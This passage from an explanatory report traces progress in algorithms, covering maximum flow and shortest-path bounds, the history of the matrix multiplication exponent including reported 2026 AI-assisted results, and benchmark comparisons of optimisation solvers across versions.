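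In 2021 several groups lowered the exponent by 1/58 for the more general problem of finding the cheapest flow. On a million links, that saves about a fifth of the steps. A year later, *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of steps to m^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as the network grows. On a million links, this cuts the steps by a factor of up to 1,000, although the o(1) term makes the actual saving smaller.

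Earlier methods of this type improved the flow in about √m rounds of about m steps each, or about m^1.5 steps in total. Chen and colleagues use slightly more than m rounds, but each takes very few steps. In every round, the program sends flow around a loop of links to get closer to the best solution. To find these loops quickly, it maintains a collection of trees that connect the network and repairs only the parts that have changed. The algorithm relies on random choices. *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2023) removed the need for them.

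The other example is finding the shortest distance from one point in a network to all the others. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method always moves on to the nearest unfinished point. With a data structure from 1987, it takes m + n log n steps for n points and m links. Because the method finishes the points in order of distance, it also sorts them. The problem asks only for the distances, but researchers generally believed that the lower bound for sorting applied here too. A 2024 proof shows that Dijkstra's method is the best possible if the program must also report the order, so any faster method has to avoid working out that order.

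Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, found a way to do this for networks with one-way links. Dijkstra's method becomes slow when it must keep a large frontier of candidate points in order. The new method first explores k links outward from the frontier without sorting, which finds the shortest routes to all points within that reach. After that, a frontier point matters only if the shortest routes to at least k points run through it. Few points can meet this condition, and the method sorts only those.

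| Problem | Old bound | New bound | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow in sparse networks | m^1.5 (1998) | m^(1+o(1)) (2022) | 24 years, apart from the small gain in 2021 |
| Shortest paths with one-way links | m + n log n (1987) | m log^(2/3) n (2025) | 38 years |

Chen and colleagues published their result eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The shortest-path paper credits no AI system, but it came out in April 2025, when researchers could have used AI without mentioning it. Its method combines two algorithms from the 1950s with a partitioning technique from earlier work on related problems. Largely the same group had already broken the barrier for two-way links in 2023.

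Waits this long can happen by chance. Even if each family improved once every 25 years on average, as Liu's figure for the 1970s implies, about a fifth would go 38 years without an improvement.

### What different stalls imply for AI

Where someone has proved that the best known algorithm is optimal, AI cannot improve its growth rate either. One of Liu's examples is matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order of multiplying several matrices that takes the fewest multiplications of numbers. For matrices measuring 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4, starting with the first two takes 432 multiplications in total, while starting with the last two takes 280. Trying every order takes time exponential in the number of matrices, n. Researchers reduced this to n³ by 1973 and to n log n in the early 1980s. A matching lower bound came only about a decade later, so in the meantime the problem looked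 open even though no better growth rate was possible.

When the best known algorithm for a problem already matches a proven limit, an AI system's failure to find a better growth rate is not evidence of weak ability. A company that announces a better one has either made a mistake or changed the problem. The limit for edit distance, however, depends on an unproven conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). An n^1.9 algorithm for edit distance may exist, and finding it would refute SETH, which would be far stronger evidence of unusual ability than an ordinary improvement.

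AI has the most room to improve algorithms where a gap is still open and progress has stalled, but comparisons with the past are also least reliable there. People closed the maximum flow gap without AI after decades, so a single closed gap is weak evidence of acceleration. If several gaps on unrelated problems closed within a few years, that would be hard to explain from the earlier record.

For some problems, algorithms keep improving, but by less each time. Shortest-path algorithms appear to have followed this pattern since the 2025 breakthrough. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound for sparse networks from m log^(2/3) n to m√(log n log log n). With base-2 logarithms and no constant factors, the new expression is smaller only for networks with more than about 10²⁹⁵ points. For a million points it is larger, at 9.3 steps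 per link instead of 7.4.

Other gains in 2026 were similarly small. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Roditty and Kadria, 2026) improved the 2023 bound for two-way links by a factor of about 1.2 at a million points. *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs* (Grishin and Zabokritskiy, 2026) improved the latest bound for one-way links by a factor of about 1.4 at the same size. Judging by its title, another preprint, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), describes a nearly linear method, which would close most of the remaining gap if the proof holds.

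AI could plausibly speed up this kind of refinement, which would increase the number of published improvements but hardly reduce the computation people need. The size of the gain at a realistic problem size is a better measure of progress than the number of improvements. It is also normal for papers to cluster after a breakthrough, as they did for flow algorithms in 2020 and 2021. Shrinking gains don't show that a problem is nearly finished, since the largest improvement in maximum flow came a year after the reduction of 1/58.

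### What an optimal algorithm leaves open

A program can become far faster without any change in its growth rate, as Bixby's linear programming solver did.

The bounds above also concern the worst case, and many real inputs are easier. Insertion sort, which puts each item into place among those before it, takes about n² steps in general but only about n on a list that is already sorted. Edit distance is also much faster to compute for similar strings. If two strings of a million letters differ by at most 100 edits, the program needs to fill in only about 200 million entries around the table's diagonal, instead of the full trillion. Some researchers look for algorithms that do as well as possible on every input, not only the worst one, a goal that *Instance optimality* describes.

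Algorithms that give approximate answers can also run faster than a bound on exact algorithms allows. Backurs and Indyk note that their argument does not extend to approximate edit distance. *Sublinear-Time Algorithms for Computing & Embedding Gap Edit Distance* (2020) describes how researchers first reached near-linear time with an error factor that grew slowly with the length of the strings, and later with a constant factor. *Approximation Schemes for Edit Distance and LCS in Quasi-Strongly Subquadratic Time* (2026) presents approximation schemes, which let the user choose how small the error should be.

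Finally, a lower bound applies only to machines limited to certain operations. The sorting proof assumes that programs can only compare items. Counting sort instead uses each number as a position in memory, and it takes linear time if the numbers are small integers. Woeginger, in *Lower bound techniques for algorithmic problems*, notes that n log n bounds often drop to n on machines that can use numbers as memory addresses. In 1999, Mikkel Thorup found a linear-time algorithm on such a machine for shortest paths over two-way links with whole-number lengths, more than two decades before anyone broke the sorting barrier for arbitrary lengths.

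## The matrix multiplication exponent, 1969 to 2026

Matrix multiplication is an open problem with an unusually clear history. Since 1969, researchers have measured progress by a single number, the exponent ω, and nearly every improvement has a date.

The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, so the exponent ω is at most 3. It is at least 2 because any method has to produce n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that the best lower bounds had long been fixed multiples of n², such as 2.5n², which do not prove that ω is above 2. Many researchers expected ω to be 2.

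### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Take two 2 × 2 matrices, the first with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the second with rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has the entries ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, so the schoolbook method uses eight multiplications. Volker Strassen found that seven are enough:

- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
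- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries:

- ae + bg = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇
- af + bh = p₃ + p₅
- ce + dg = p₂ + p₄
- cf + dh = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆

In the second line, for example, p₃ + p₅ = af − ah + ah + bh, and the two terms in ah cancel.

One saved multiplication matters because the letters can also stand for matrices. For matrices, XY and YX usually differ, but Strassen's formulas always keep the left factor on the left. A program can therefore cut each n × n matrix into four blocks of side n/2, multiply the blocks with seven products, and treat each of those products in the same way. After log₂ n halvings only single numbers remain, and the number of multiplications is

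7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.807

For matrices with a million rows, this is about 7 × 10¹⁶ multiplications instead of 10¹⁸, a 14-fold reduction. The extra additions don't change the exponent, but they raise the constant. Pernet, Dumas and Sedoglavic (2025), in *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication*, put the total at about 7n^2.807 operations, against 2n³ for the schoolbook method. By that count, the reduction at a million rows is only about fourfold, and recursing down to single entries takes fewer operations than the schoolbook method only above roughly 670 rows.

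The same reasoning works for any block size. A scheme that multiplies m × m matrices with r multiplications, without swapping the order of factors, gives an exponent of log_m r.

### Approximate formulas and bundled products

The next improvement came nine years later, when Victor Pan lowered the exponent slightly. The large reductions came from formulas that compute several products together and may leave an error that shrinks with a chosen parameter, as Pass (2026) describes them in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

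Allowing a small error can reduce the number of multiplications. Suppose a program needs a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, which normally take three multiplications. It can approximate the second number with only two by computing a₀b₀ and (a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁) for some tiny ε, subtracting the first product from the second and dividing by ε. With a₀ = 2, a₁ = 3, b₀ = 4, b₁ = 5 and ε = 0.001, the result is 22.015 instead of 22. Dario Bini and colleagues used formulas of this type in 1979. Bini also showed how to remove the error at the end without affecting the exponent.

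Arnold Schönhage then found that unrelated products can be cheaper together than apart. One of his examples combines a column of four numbers times a row of four, which takes 16 multiplications, with the inner product of two lists of nine numbers, which takes 9. Separately they take 25, but an approximate formula computes both with 17. He proved that such a bundle limits ω even though neither product involves square matrices. If the products take v₁, v₂ and so on multiplications by the schoolbook method, and the bundle takes r, then

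v₁^(ω/3) + v₂^(ω/3) + … ≤ r

Here 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, which gives ω < 2.55. Refinements brought Schönhage's published bound to 2.522 in 1981.

### The laser method step by step

Strassen introduced the laser method in 1986, and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd used it to reach an exponent of 2.3755 in 1990. The method starts with a bundle of overlapping products that can be computed efficiently, and extracts matrix products that don't overlap. The bundle is a tensor, a three-dimensional table that records which inputs to multiply and which output each product goes to. In *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams divide such algorithms into two parts: an efficient way to compute the tensor, and a proof that the tensor is useful for multiplying matrices.

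A simple version of Coppersmith and Winograd's bundle has inputs x₀ to x_q and y₀ to y_q. Its outputs are x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for every i from 1 to q, and the sum x₁y₁ + … + x_qy_q. These outputs contain 3q products, but an approximate formula needs only q + 2 multiplications. For q = 8, it needs 10 multiplications instead of 24.

The bundle holds three small matrix products: a number times a list, a list times a number, and an inner product of two lists. The first two add into the same outputs, and the third shares inputs with both, so Schönhage's inequality does not apply until the laser method separates them.

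1. Combine N copies of the bundle by nesting them, as Strassen nested his blocks. The whole now costs (q + 2)^N multiplications and contains 3^N tasks, one for each way of choosing one of the three products in every copy.
2. Keep only the tasks that choose each of the three products equally often. Each of these tasks multiplies two square matrices with q^(N/3) rows.
3. Set some of the inputs and outputs to zero, so that the surviving tasks no longer share any. A careful choice leaves about 6.75^(N/3) of them.
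4. Apply Schönhage's inequality to the survivors. It gives 6.75^(N/3) × q^(ωN/3) ≤ (q + 2)^N, or q^ω ≤ (q + 2)³/6.75.

For q = 8 the right-hand side is about 148, so ω is at most 2.404. Coppersmith and Winograd lowered the bound to 2.3755 by adding three more products to the bundle, which required no extra multiplications, and by analysing the copies in pairs.

### The record and its shape

*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the main bounds. The last column of the table shows the speed-up from each fall in the exponent for matrices with a million rows, ignoring constants. The speed-up is a million raised to the power of the fall.

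| Year | Researchers | Upper bound on ω | Speed-up over the previous bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807355 | 14-fold |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | 17% |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | 25% |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 35-fold |
| 1982 | Romani | 2.517 | 7% |
| 1982 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.495548 | 34% |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 26% |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 | 4.2-fold |
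| 2010 | Stothers | 2.37369 | 2.5% |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | 1.1% |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 | 0.05% |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 | 0.006% |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 1.4% |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 | 0.4% |
| 2024 (published 2025) | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 0.3% |

From 1969 to 1990 the exponent fell by 0.43, which corresponds to a speedup by a factor of about 390. That averages 33 percent a year, almost the same as the hardware baseline of 32 percent. But two steps, Schönhage's in 1981 and Coppersmith and Winograd's in 1990, account for 84 percent of the fall in the exponent.

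The bound then did not improve for twenty years. Between 2010 and 2024 it fell by another 0.0024, which reduces the computation needed for matrices with a million rows by about 3 percent. From 1990 to 2024 the total reduction was 6 percent, or less than 0.2 percent a year. At that rate, the computation needed would take about 400 years to halve.

A count of records would hide this slowdown, since the table has seven from 1978 to 1990 and seven after 1990.

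### Larger groups and combination loss

Davie and Stothers (2013), in *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication*, call the result that ended the stall a "small improvement" obtained by extending the 1990 method. Coppersmith and Winograd had analysed copies of the bundle in pairs, and Andrew Stothers analysed them in groups of four. Virginia Vassilevska Williams later used groups of eight, and François Le Gall used groups of 32. Larger groups let more of the small products merge into bigger matrix products, but each doubling brought a smaller improvement.

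In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and Le Gall showed that this form of the analysis could never bring the bound below 2.3725, however large the groups. Even a broad family of generalisations could not get below about 2.3078. The 2021 bound was 0.0004 above the 2.3725 limit, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described it as "the end of the line" for the method.

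Two years later Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got below the 2.3725 limit by changing the analysis. In step 3 above, the older method zeroes inputs and outputs until no two surviving tasks share a block of variables. But with grouped copies, a task may use only part of a block, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any variables. The older method discarded such combinations unnecessarily. Their combination loss analysis keeps many of them by allowing sharing in one of the three sets of variables (the two inputs and the output) and then removing the remaining overlaps.

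This gain has a price. In the simple bundle, the best plan was to use its three products equally often. With large groups there are thousands of kinds of task, and researchers have to decide how large a share of the copies to give each kind. Every permitted choice of shares produces a bound,

ω ≤ (C − E) / M

where C is the logarithm of the number of multiplications, E the logarithm of the number of surviving independent products, and M the logarithm of their side length. For the simple bundle with q = 8, using base-2 logarithms and counting per copy, C = 3.32, E = 0.92 and M = 1, which gives 2.40 again. Zadeh's construction has C = 22.459, E = 8.106 and M = 6.053.

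The search for a better exponent had thus become partly a search for better numbers in a fixed formula. Researchers have to prove only that a choice of shares is permitted, not that it is the best one. Computers can check exactly whether a choice is permitted, so the problem is well suited to automated search.

### August 2026: a better search

METR observed that humans had proved every improvement to the exponent, which was true up to the 2024 bound. The first documented AI contribution to a record came in August 2026. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026), by a group from Google DeepMind and three universities, lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

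Dupont and colleagues kept the formula and enlarged the search. Alman and colleagues had divided the groups of copies into three levels of ever smaller groups, and the new search added a fourth. This raised the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million. Part of the increase is padding, which the program needs to process many parts of the problem in parallel on graphics chips. The earlier software processed the parts one at a time.

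The new optimiser, which people designed, uses a technique from machine learning. It starts from random shares, calculates how a slight change in each one would affect the bound, adjusts them all to lower it, and repeats. This lowered the bound by about 0.000097.

The group then gave the program to AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics chip, and its score was the bound it reached. This brought the total improvement to 0.000162, about 60 percent of which came before AlphaEvolve.

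The 40 percent is probably an upper estimate of what the rewritten code contributed. AlphaEvolve did best when each new version started from the best solution its predecessor had found, so later versions also benefited from all the earlier computing time. Dupont and colleagues report no run in which the original optimiser received the same extra time.

For matrices with a million rows, the whole step reduces the estimated number of operations by about 0.2 percent. Dupont and colleagues call it comparable to most improvements of the past 40 years, but five of the seven records set between 2010 and 2024 were larger. They expected a big improvement to need new mathematical ideas.

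Two more laser-method bounds followed in early October. A developer who publishes as BSD released a computational certificate for 2.371169353, with a title that mentions a MacBook and a proof assistant. Zadeh's bound of 2.37115924 came a day later. He states that he used generative AI tools to help with the numerical exploration, the software and the manuscript. He cites BSD's certificate but does not say whether BSD used AI.

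Zadeh also used four levels, but only 212,820 parameters, because he assumed symmetries that let many parts of the construction share the same values. Other factors therefore mattered more than the size of the search. He rescaled the parameters so that rare kinds of task would still affect the optimisation. He also balanced three competing quantities at each stage, because the smallest limits the result. A separate program verified the final numbers using exact fractions.

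### Nine fourths

By then a different approach had overtaken the laser method. According to Maier, OpenAI reported a bound below 2.258 in late September 2026 and released a proof of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Maier describes the collection containing both results as machine-generated mathematics. For matrices with a million rows, the fall from 2.371177 to 2.25 reduces the theoretical operation count by a factor of 5.3, more than any single step since 1981.

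The proof starts from polynomials instead of Coppersmith and Winograd's bundle. Multiplying two polynomials with 100 coefficients each takes 10,000 multiplications by the schoolbook method. A program can instead evaluate both at 199 points, multiply the two values at each point, and reconstruct the product from the 199 results. Evaluating and reconstructing only require multiplying by fixed constants, which doesn't count towards the exponent. Polynomials are connected to matrices because a polynomial with one coefficient is just a number, and multiplying it by a longer polynomial is the same as multiplying a number by a list, the simplest matrix product.

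Pass explains how to pack several of these polynomial products into fewer. Suppose a program has to multiply one polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1). It forms the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where the factor z shifts the coefficients one place. It multiplies each difference by A, shifts the results by increasing amounts and adds them up. All the middle terms cancel, leaving

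AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1)

If c is large enough, the two terms do not overlap, and the program can read off AP₁. The differences then give the other products one after another. So far this saves nothing, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials. But a stretch of zeros lies between the two remaining terms, and the program can place part of one more product there, multiplied by a tiny ε as in Bini's formulas. It now gets c + 2 results from c multiplications.

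For polynomials of length L and c = 3L, the number of results grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c and the length by a factor of 1 + 3/c. Repeating the packing in many variables and in all three roles (left input, right input and output) leads to any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is 2.367, lower than any exponent obtained with the laser method in four decades. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2 and the exponent approaches 9/4.

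The evidence for this bound is strong. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, lists a version of the 13-page proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians outside OpenAI have also worked through the proof and extended it. OpenAI proved the bound for the complex numbers, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved it for every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. OpenAI's argument gave no algorithm, but Pass used it to produce an explicit algorithm for whole numbers. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave further derivations. All of these results build on OpenAI's constructions, so they confirm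 the bound but are not independent discoveries of it.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Bound on ω | Documented AI use | Speed-up over the 2024 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | AlphaEvolve revised the optimiser | 0.22% |
| Late September | OpenAI | 2.258 | Machine-generated | 4.8-fold |
| 2 October | OpenAI | 2.25 | Machine-generated | 5.3-fold |
| 5 October | BSD | 2.371169353 | None stated by Zadeh | 0.23% |
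| 6 October | Zadeh | 2.37115924 | Help with exploration, software and text | 0.25% |

The speed-ups are again for matrices with a million rows and leave out constant factors. On these dates, the BSD and Zadeh bounds improved the laser method but were not records for ω.

### Whether the exponent can fall further

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. Like the 2.3725 limit, this applies to only one line of argument, and a new idea might get below it.

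In a 111-page preprint on 24 November, OpenAI made the much stronger claim that ω is exactly 9/4, so no algorithm can do better. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* attributes the result to an unnamed OpenAI model. Maier outlines the argument, which assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and derives a contradiction. Such an algorithm could compress networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. Repeated compression would eventually make a network smaller than another proven lower bound allows.

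This claim is less secure than the upper bound. OpenAI says it has formalised the result in Lean, but the formal version leaves out algorithms that use division. That omission matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions, at least over infinite fields. More importantly, as of 30 November, Maier knew of no independent run of the Lean check and no public assessment by a specialist. The proof also relies on companion papers released the same day. In October, OpenAI had withdrawn three unformalised manuscripts in another field after a sign error was found.

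If the proof is correct, the expectation that ω equals 2 was wrong, and the problem of finding the exponent is settled, as sorting is. The proof would also rule out a bound below 2.239 from the smallest version of Coppersmith and Winograd's bundle, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had noted was still possible under the known limits.

### Why the records do not speed up programs

*Towards Faster Feasible Matrix Multiplication* (2025) considers only algorithms that work for matrices of a realistic size. Pan reached the best exponent among these, 2.7734, in 1982, and it was still the record in August 2025. That exponent implies a gain of about 60 percent over Strassen's first algorithm for matrices with a million rows.

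The laser method cannot help because it needs enormous matrices. In the simple version with q = 8, N copies of the bundle produce matrices with 2^N rows. Twenty-one copies give two million rows, and the estimate of how many tasks survive is accurate only when N is far larger. Quanta Magazine (2022) described the record algorithms as "of purely theoretical interest". Even ignoring constant factors, the August 2026 step would double the speed only for matrices whose number of rows has more than 1,800 digits. Pass's explicit algorithm for 9/4 also needs enormous matrices, and he calls it "galactic" because of its constants.

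Fast methods can also be less accurate. Pernet and colleagues point out that these methods add numbers together and later cancel them, which magnifies rounding errors.

### Small matrices

Researchers also look for schemes like Strassen's for small matrices of a fixed size. These use few enough operations to be practical, but the best ones are hard to find. Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine in *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that even 3 × 3 matrices were not fully solved. The best known scheme for them dates from 1976 and uses 23 multiplications. A scheme would have to use at most 21 to beat Strassen's exponent.

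For 4 × 4 matrices, applying Strassen's scheme twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but only for binary arithmetic, in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor treated the search as a game in which each move added one multiplication to the scheme and the aim was to complete the product in as few moves as possible. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme for 5 × 5 binary matrices and found one with 95.

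In May 2025 AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. DeepMind's announcement, which a user quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), said that Strassen's algorithm had been the best known "in this setting". Critics replied that much older schemes need 48 or fewer. In 1968 Winograd had published the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

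Each of the 16 entries in a 4 × 4 product then takes two multiplications instead of four, for a total of 32. Terms like x₁x₂ depend only on the row and terms like y₁y₂ only on the column, so the program computes each once per row or column. This adds 16 multiplications, bringing the total to 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

Both sides have a point. Winograd's identity works only if x₂y₂ = y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so a program cannot apply it to blocks. AlphaEvolve's scheme works on blocks and gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792. This makes it new in the way that matters for larger matrices, although Pan's 1982 exponent is lower. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a scheme with 48 multiplications that does not need complex numbers.

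Algorithms can also improve in ways other than using fewer multiplications. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood, 2026) uses special features of 6 × 6 schemes to lower the exponent from 2.8075 to 2.8019 while keeping the constant reasonable. For matrices with a million rows, the lower exponent gives an improvement of about 8 percent, some 35 times that of the August 2026 record, in an algorithm that people might run in practice.

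## Old and new solvers compared on the same machine

A better exponent may never make a program faster, so researchers also measure speed directly. They run successive versions of a program on the same problems and the same machine, so that only the software differs.

The method needs old programs that still run, which are hard to find. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers about twenty years apart and found that the old ones failed on one of their newer computers. A modern test machine also favours newer software, because its processor has several cores and special instructions that a program from 2001 does not use.

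### Three kinds of problem

Most of these tests concern linear programs, mixed-integer programs and satisfiability problems.

Suppose a workshop has 24 hours of labour and 6 planks. A clock takes 6 hours and 1 plank and earns $50. A bench takes 4 hours and 2 planks and earns $40. If the workshop could sell fractions of an item, finding the most profitable plan would be a linear program, and the solution would be 3 clocks and 1.5 benches, for $210.

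If the workshop can sell only whole items, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program. Rounding down to 3 clocks and 1 bench earns $190, but 4 clocks and no benches earn $200. Solvers find the best whole-number plan by branch and bound. They solve the linear program first. Its solution includes 1.5 benches, so they split the problem into two cases, at most 1 bench and at least 2. They solve a linear program for each case, split again where the answer is still fractional, and drop any case that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. The workshop problem takes five linear programs.

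A cutting plane can make the splitting unnecessary. Adding the labour limit to twice the plank limit gives 8 × (clocks + benches) ≤ 36, so the total is at most 4.5 items, or 4 if the items must be whole. With that extra constraint of 4, the linear program gives 4 clocks straight away.

Satisfiability problems contain only true-or-false choices. Suppose Ann or Ben must work a shift, Cara must work if Ann does, Ben must work if Cara does, and Ben and Cara refuse to work together. A solver that tries Ann has to add Cara and then Ben, which breaks the last rule. Modern solvers trace the contradiction to Cara alone and record that she cannot work, so they never try her again. This is called clause learning. With Cara ruled out, Ann cannot work either, so Ben works alone.

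### Twelve versions of one commercial solver

The best-known series comes from Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). In late 2007 he began running twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 mixed-integer models from industry and universities, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) per run. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the models that at least one of them solved, divided the old time by the new, and calculated the geometric mean. He then multiplied the eleven means to get a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times.

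Three of the eleven steps were especially large. The second version he tested was 3.1 times faster than the first. A 1994 version became nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor when the dual simplex algorithm, a method for linear programs, matured. The 1998 version, CPLEX 6.5, was more than 10 times faster than the one before it. Together, these three steps made the solver about 170 times faster, and the other eight combined contributed about the same factor.

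Before 1998, commercial solvers still relied on branch-and-bound methods from the 1970s, although researchers had published better ones. Two studies in the 1980s had even modified commercial programs and solved real problems that had looked intractable. For CPLEX 6.5, the developers set out to include as many of the published ideas as possible. Bixby lists the main ingredients of the new generation of solvers in his 2015 slides:

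- about nine families of cutting planes;
- presolve, which simplifies a model before the search starts, and repeated simplification during the search;
- twelve quick methods for finding a good whole-number solution early, which lets the solver drop more cases;
- better rules for choosing where to split, influenced by work on the travelling salesman problem.

On one scheduling model, the number of cases fell from 489,870 with the 1997 version of the solver to 12 with the 2007 version. This count does not depend on the machine's speed.

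The slides label the 1998 gain "Mined Theoretical Backlog". An AI system that only implemented published methods could cause a similar jump in any field with such a backlog.

The later part of Bixby's series follows Gurobi instead of CPLEX. He reports that Gurobi's first release performed about as well as CPLEX 11 on public benchmarks, and that Gurobi had become another 16.2 times faster by 2012. Multiplying the CPLEX and Gurobi gains gives a speedup of about 470,000 times over 21 years, or a doubling roughly every 13 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives this rate but says the whole trend was measured on the 1,892 models, which Bixby describes using only for the CPLEX versions.

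### The same two versions, compared directly

Multiplying the speed-ups from one version to the next has a large effect on the total. According to Koch and colleagues, Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly on 1,734 models and found a speed-up of 67.9. Bixby's figure for the same two versions is about 435 times as large. Lodi's models probably came from the same library as Bixby's, since both used a time limit of 30,000 seconds and Lodi's full set of 1,852 models is the same size as the one in Bixby's later slides.

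The difference almost certainly comes from models that the old version could not finish. An invented example with a limit of 30,000 seconds shows how:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10,000 s | 1,000 s | 100 s |
| Model B | unfinished | unfinished | 3,000 s |

Bixby's method counts only model A in the first step, because neither version solves B, so the gain is 10. In the second step, A gains another factor of 10, and B counts as 30,000 / 3,000 = 10. The chained total is 10 × 10 = 100. In a direct comparison of versions 1 and 3, A gains a factor of 100 but B still counts as 10, so the geometric mean is √(100 × 10), or about 32.

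The direct figure is too low if version 1 would have needed months to solve B. The chained figure assumes that version 2 sped up B as much as it sped up A, which nobody tested. In Lodi's test, the 1991 version solved 15 percent of the models and the 2007 version solved 67 percent, so most of the running times recorded for the 1991 version were the time limit.

The chained total implies a gain of 90 percent a year, and the direct total implies 30 percent. The true rate for a typical hard model is probably between the two, but the evidence does not show where.

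### The best solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues also compared the fastest of several solvers from about 2001 with the fastest of several from about 2020 on each problem, allowing up to 24 hours. The new software was about 9 times faster on the 56 linear programs that both groups solved, and about 50 times faster on the 105 mixed-integer programs.

To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues needed software that had not changed. CPLEX contains a routine for network problems that takes the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions. On a modern processor, both versions took an average of 56 seconds. On an 870 MHz Pentium III, the old version took 1,146 seconds, about 20 times as long. But when they kept the modern processor's other cores busy, the average rose to 121 seconds, which reduced the hardware gain to about 9 times.

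On an otherwise idle machine, hardware and software improvements together made solving mixed-integer programs about 1,000 times faster, so a problem that took 15 minutes in 2001 takes less than a second. Software contributed more to this gain than hardware. For linear programs, hardware contributed more, and the ninefold gain from software came partly from having more solvers to choose from. Often a particular method in a particular solver had not become faster, even though the fastest available option had.

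The 50-fold figure also includes some help from hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while the old mixed-integer solvers used one, so the purely algorithmic gain was probably somewhat smaller.

The combined speedup from hardware and software varied widely between problems. One airline model ran 33 times faster, and another problem ran 43,725 times faster, dropping from more than 32 hours to under 3 seconds. The old solver had examined 28,354 cases for the second problem, while the new one had to solve only the first linear program. New solvers finished 25 of 339 problems after just the first linear program, compared with 2 for the old ones.

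Koch and colleagues could not determine how much each technique contributed to the 50-fold gain, because companies keep many of their methods secret and the techniques affect one another. For example, removing some variables may let the solver remove others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that no single technique explains the progress.

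### How unsolved problems change the average

The 50-fold average excludes the problems on which solvers improved most. Of the 240 problems from MIPLIB 2017, a public library of mixed-integer programs, 149 were still unsolved after each old solver had run for a day on a modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these and solved 123 of them within ten minutes.

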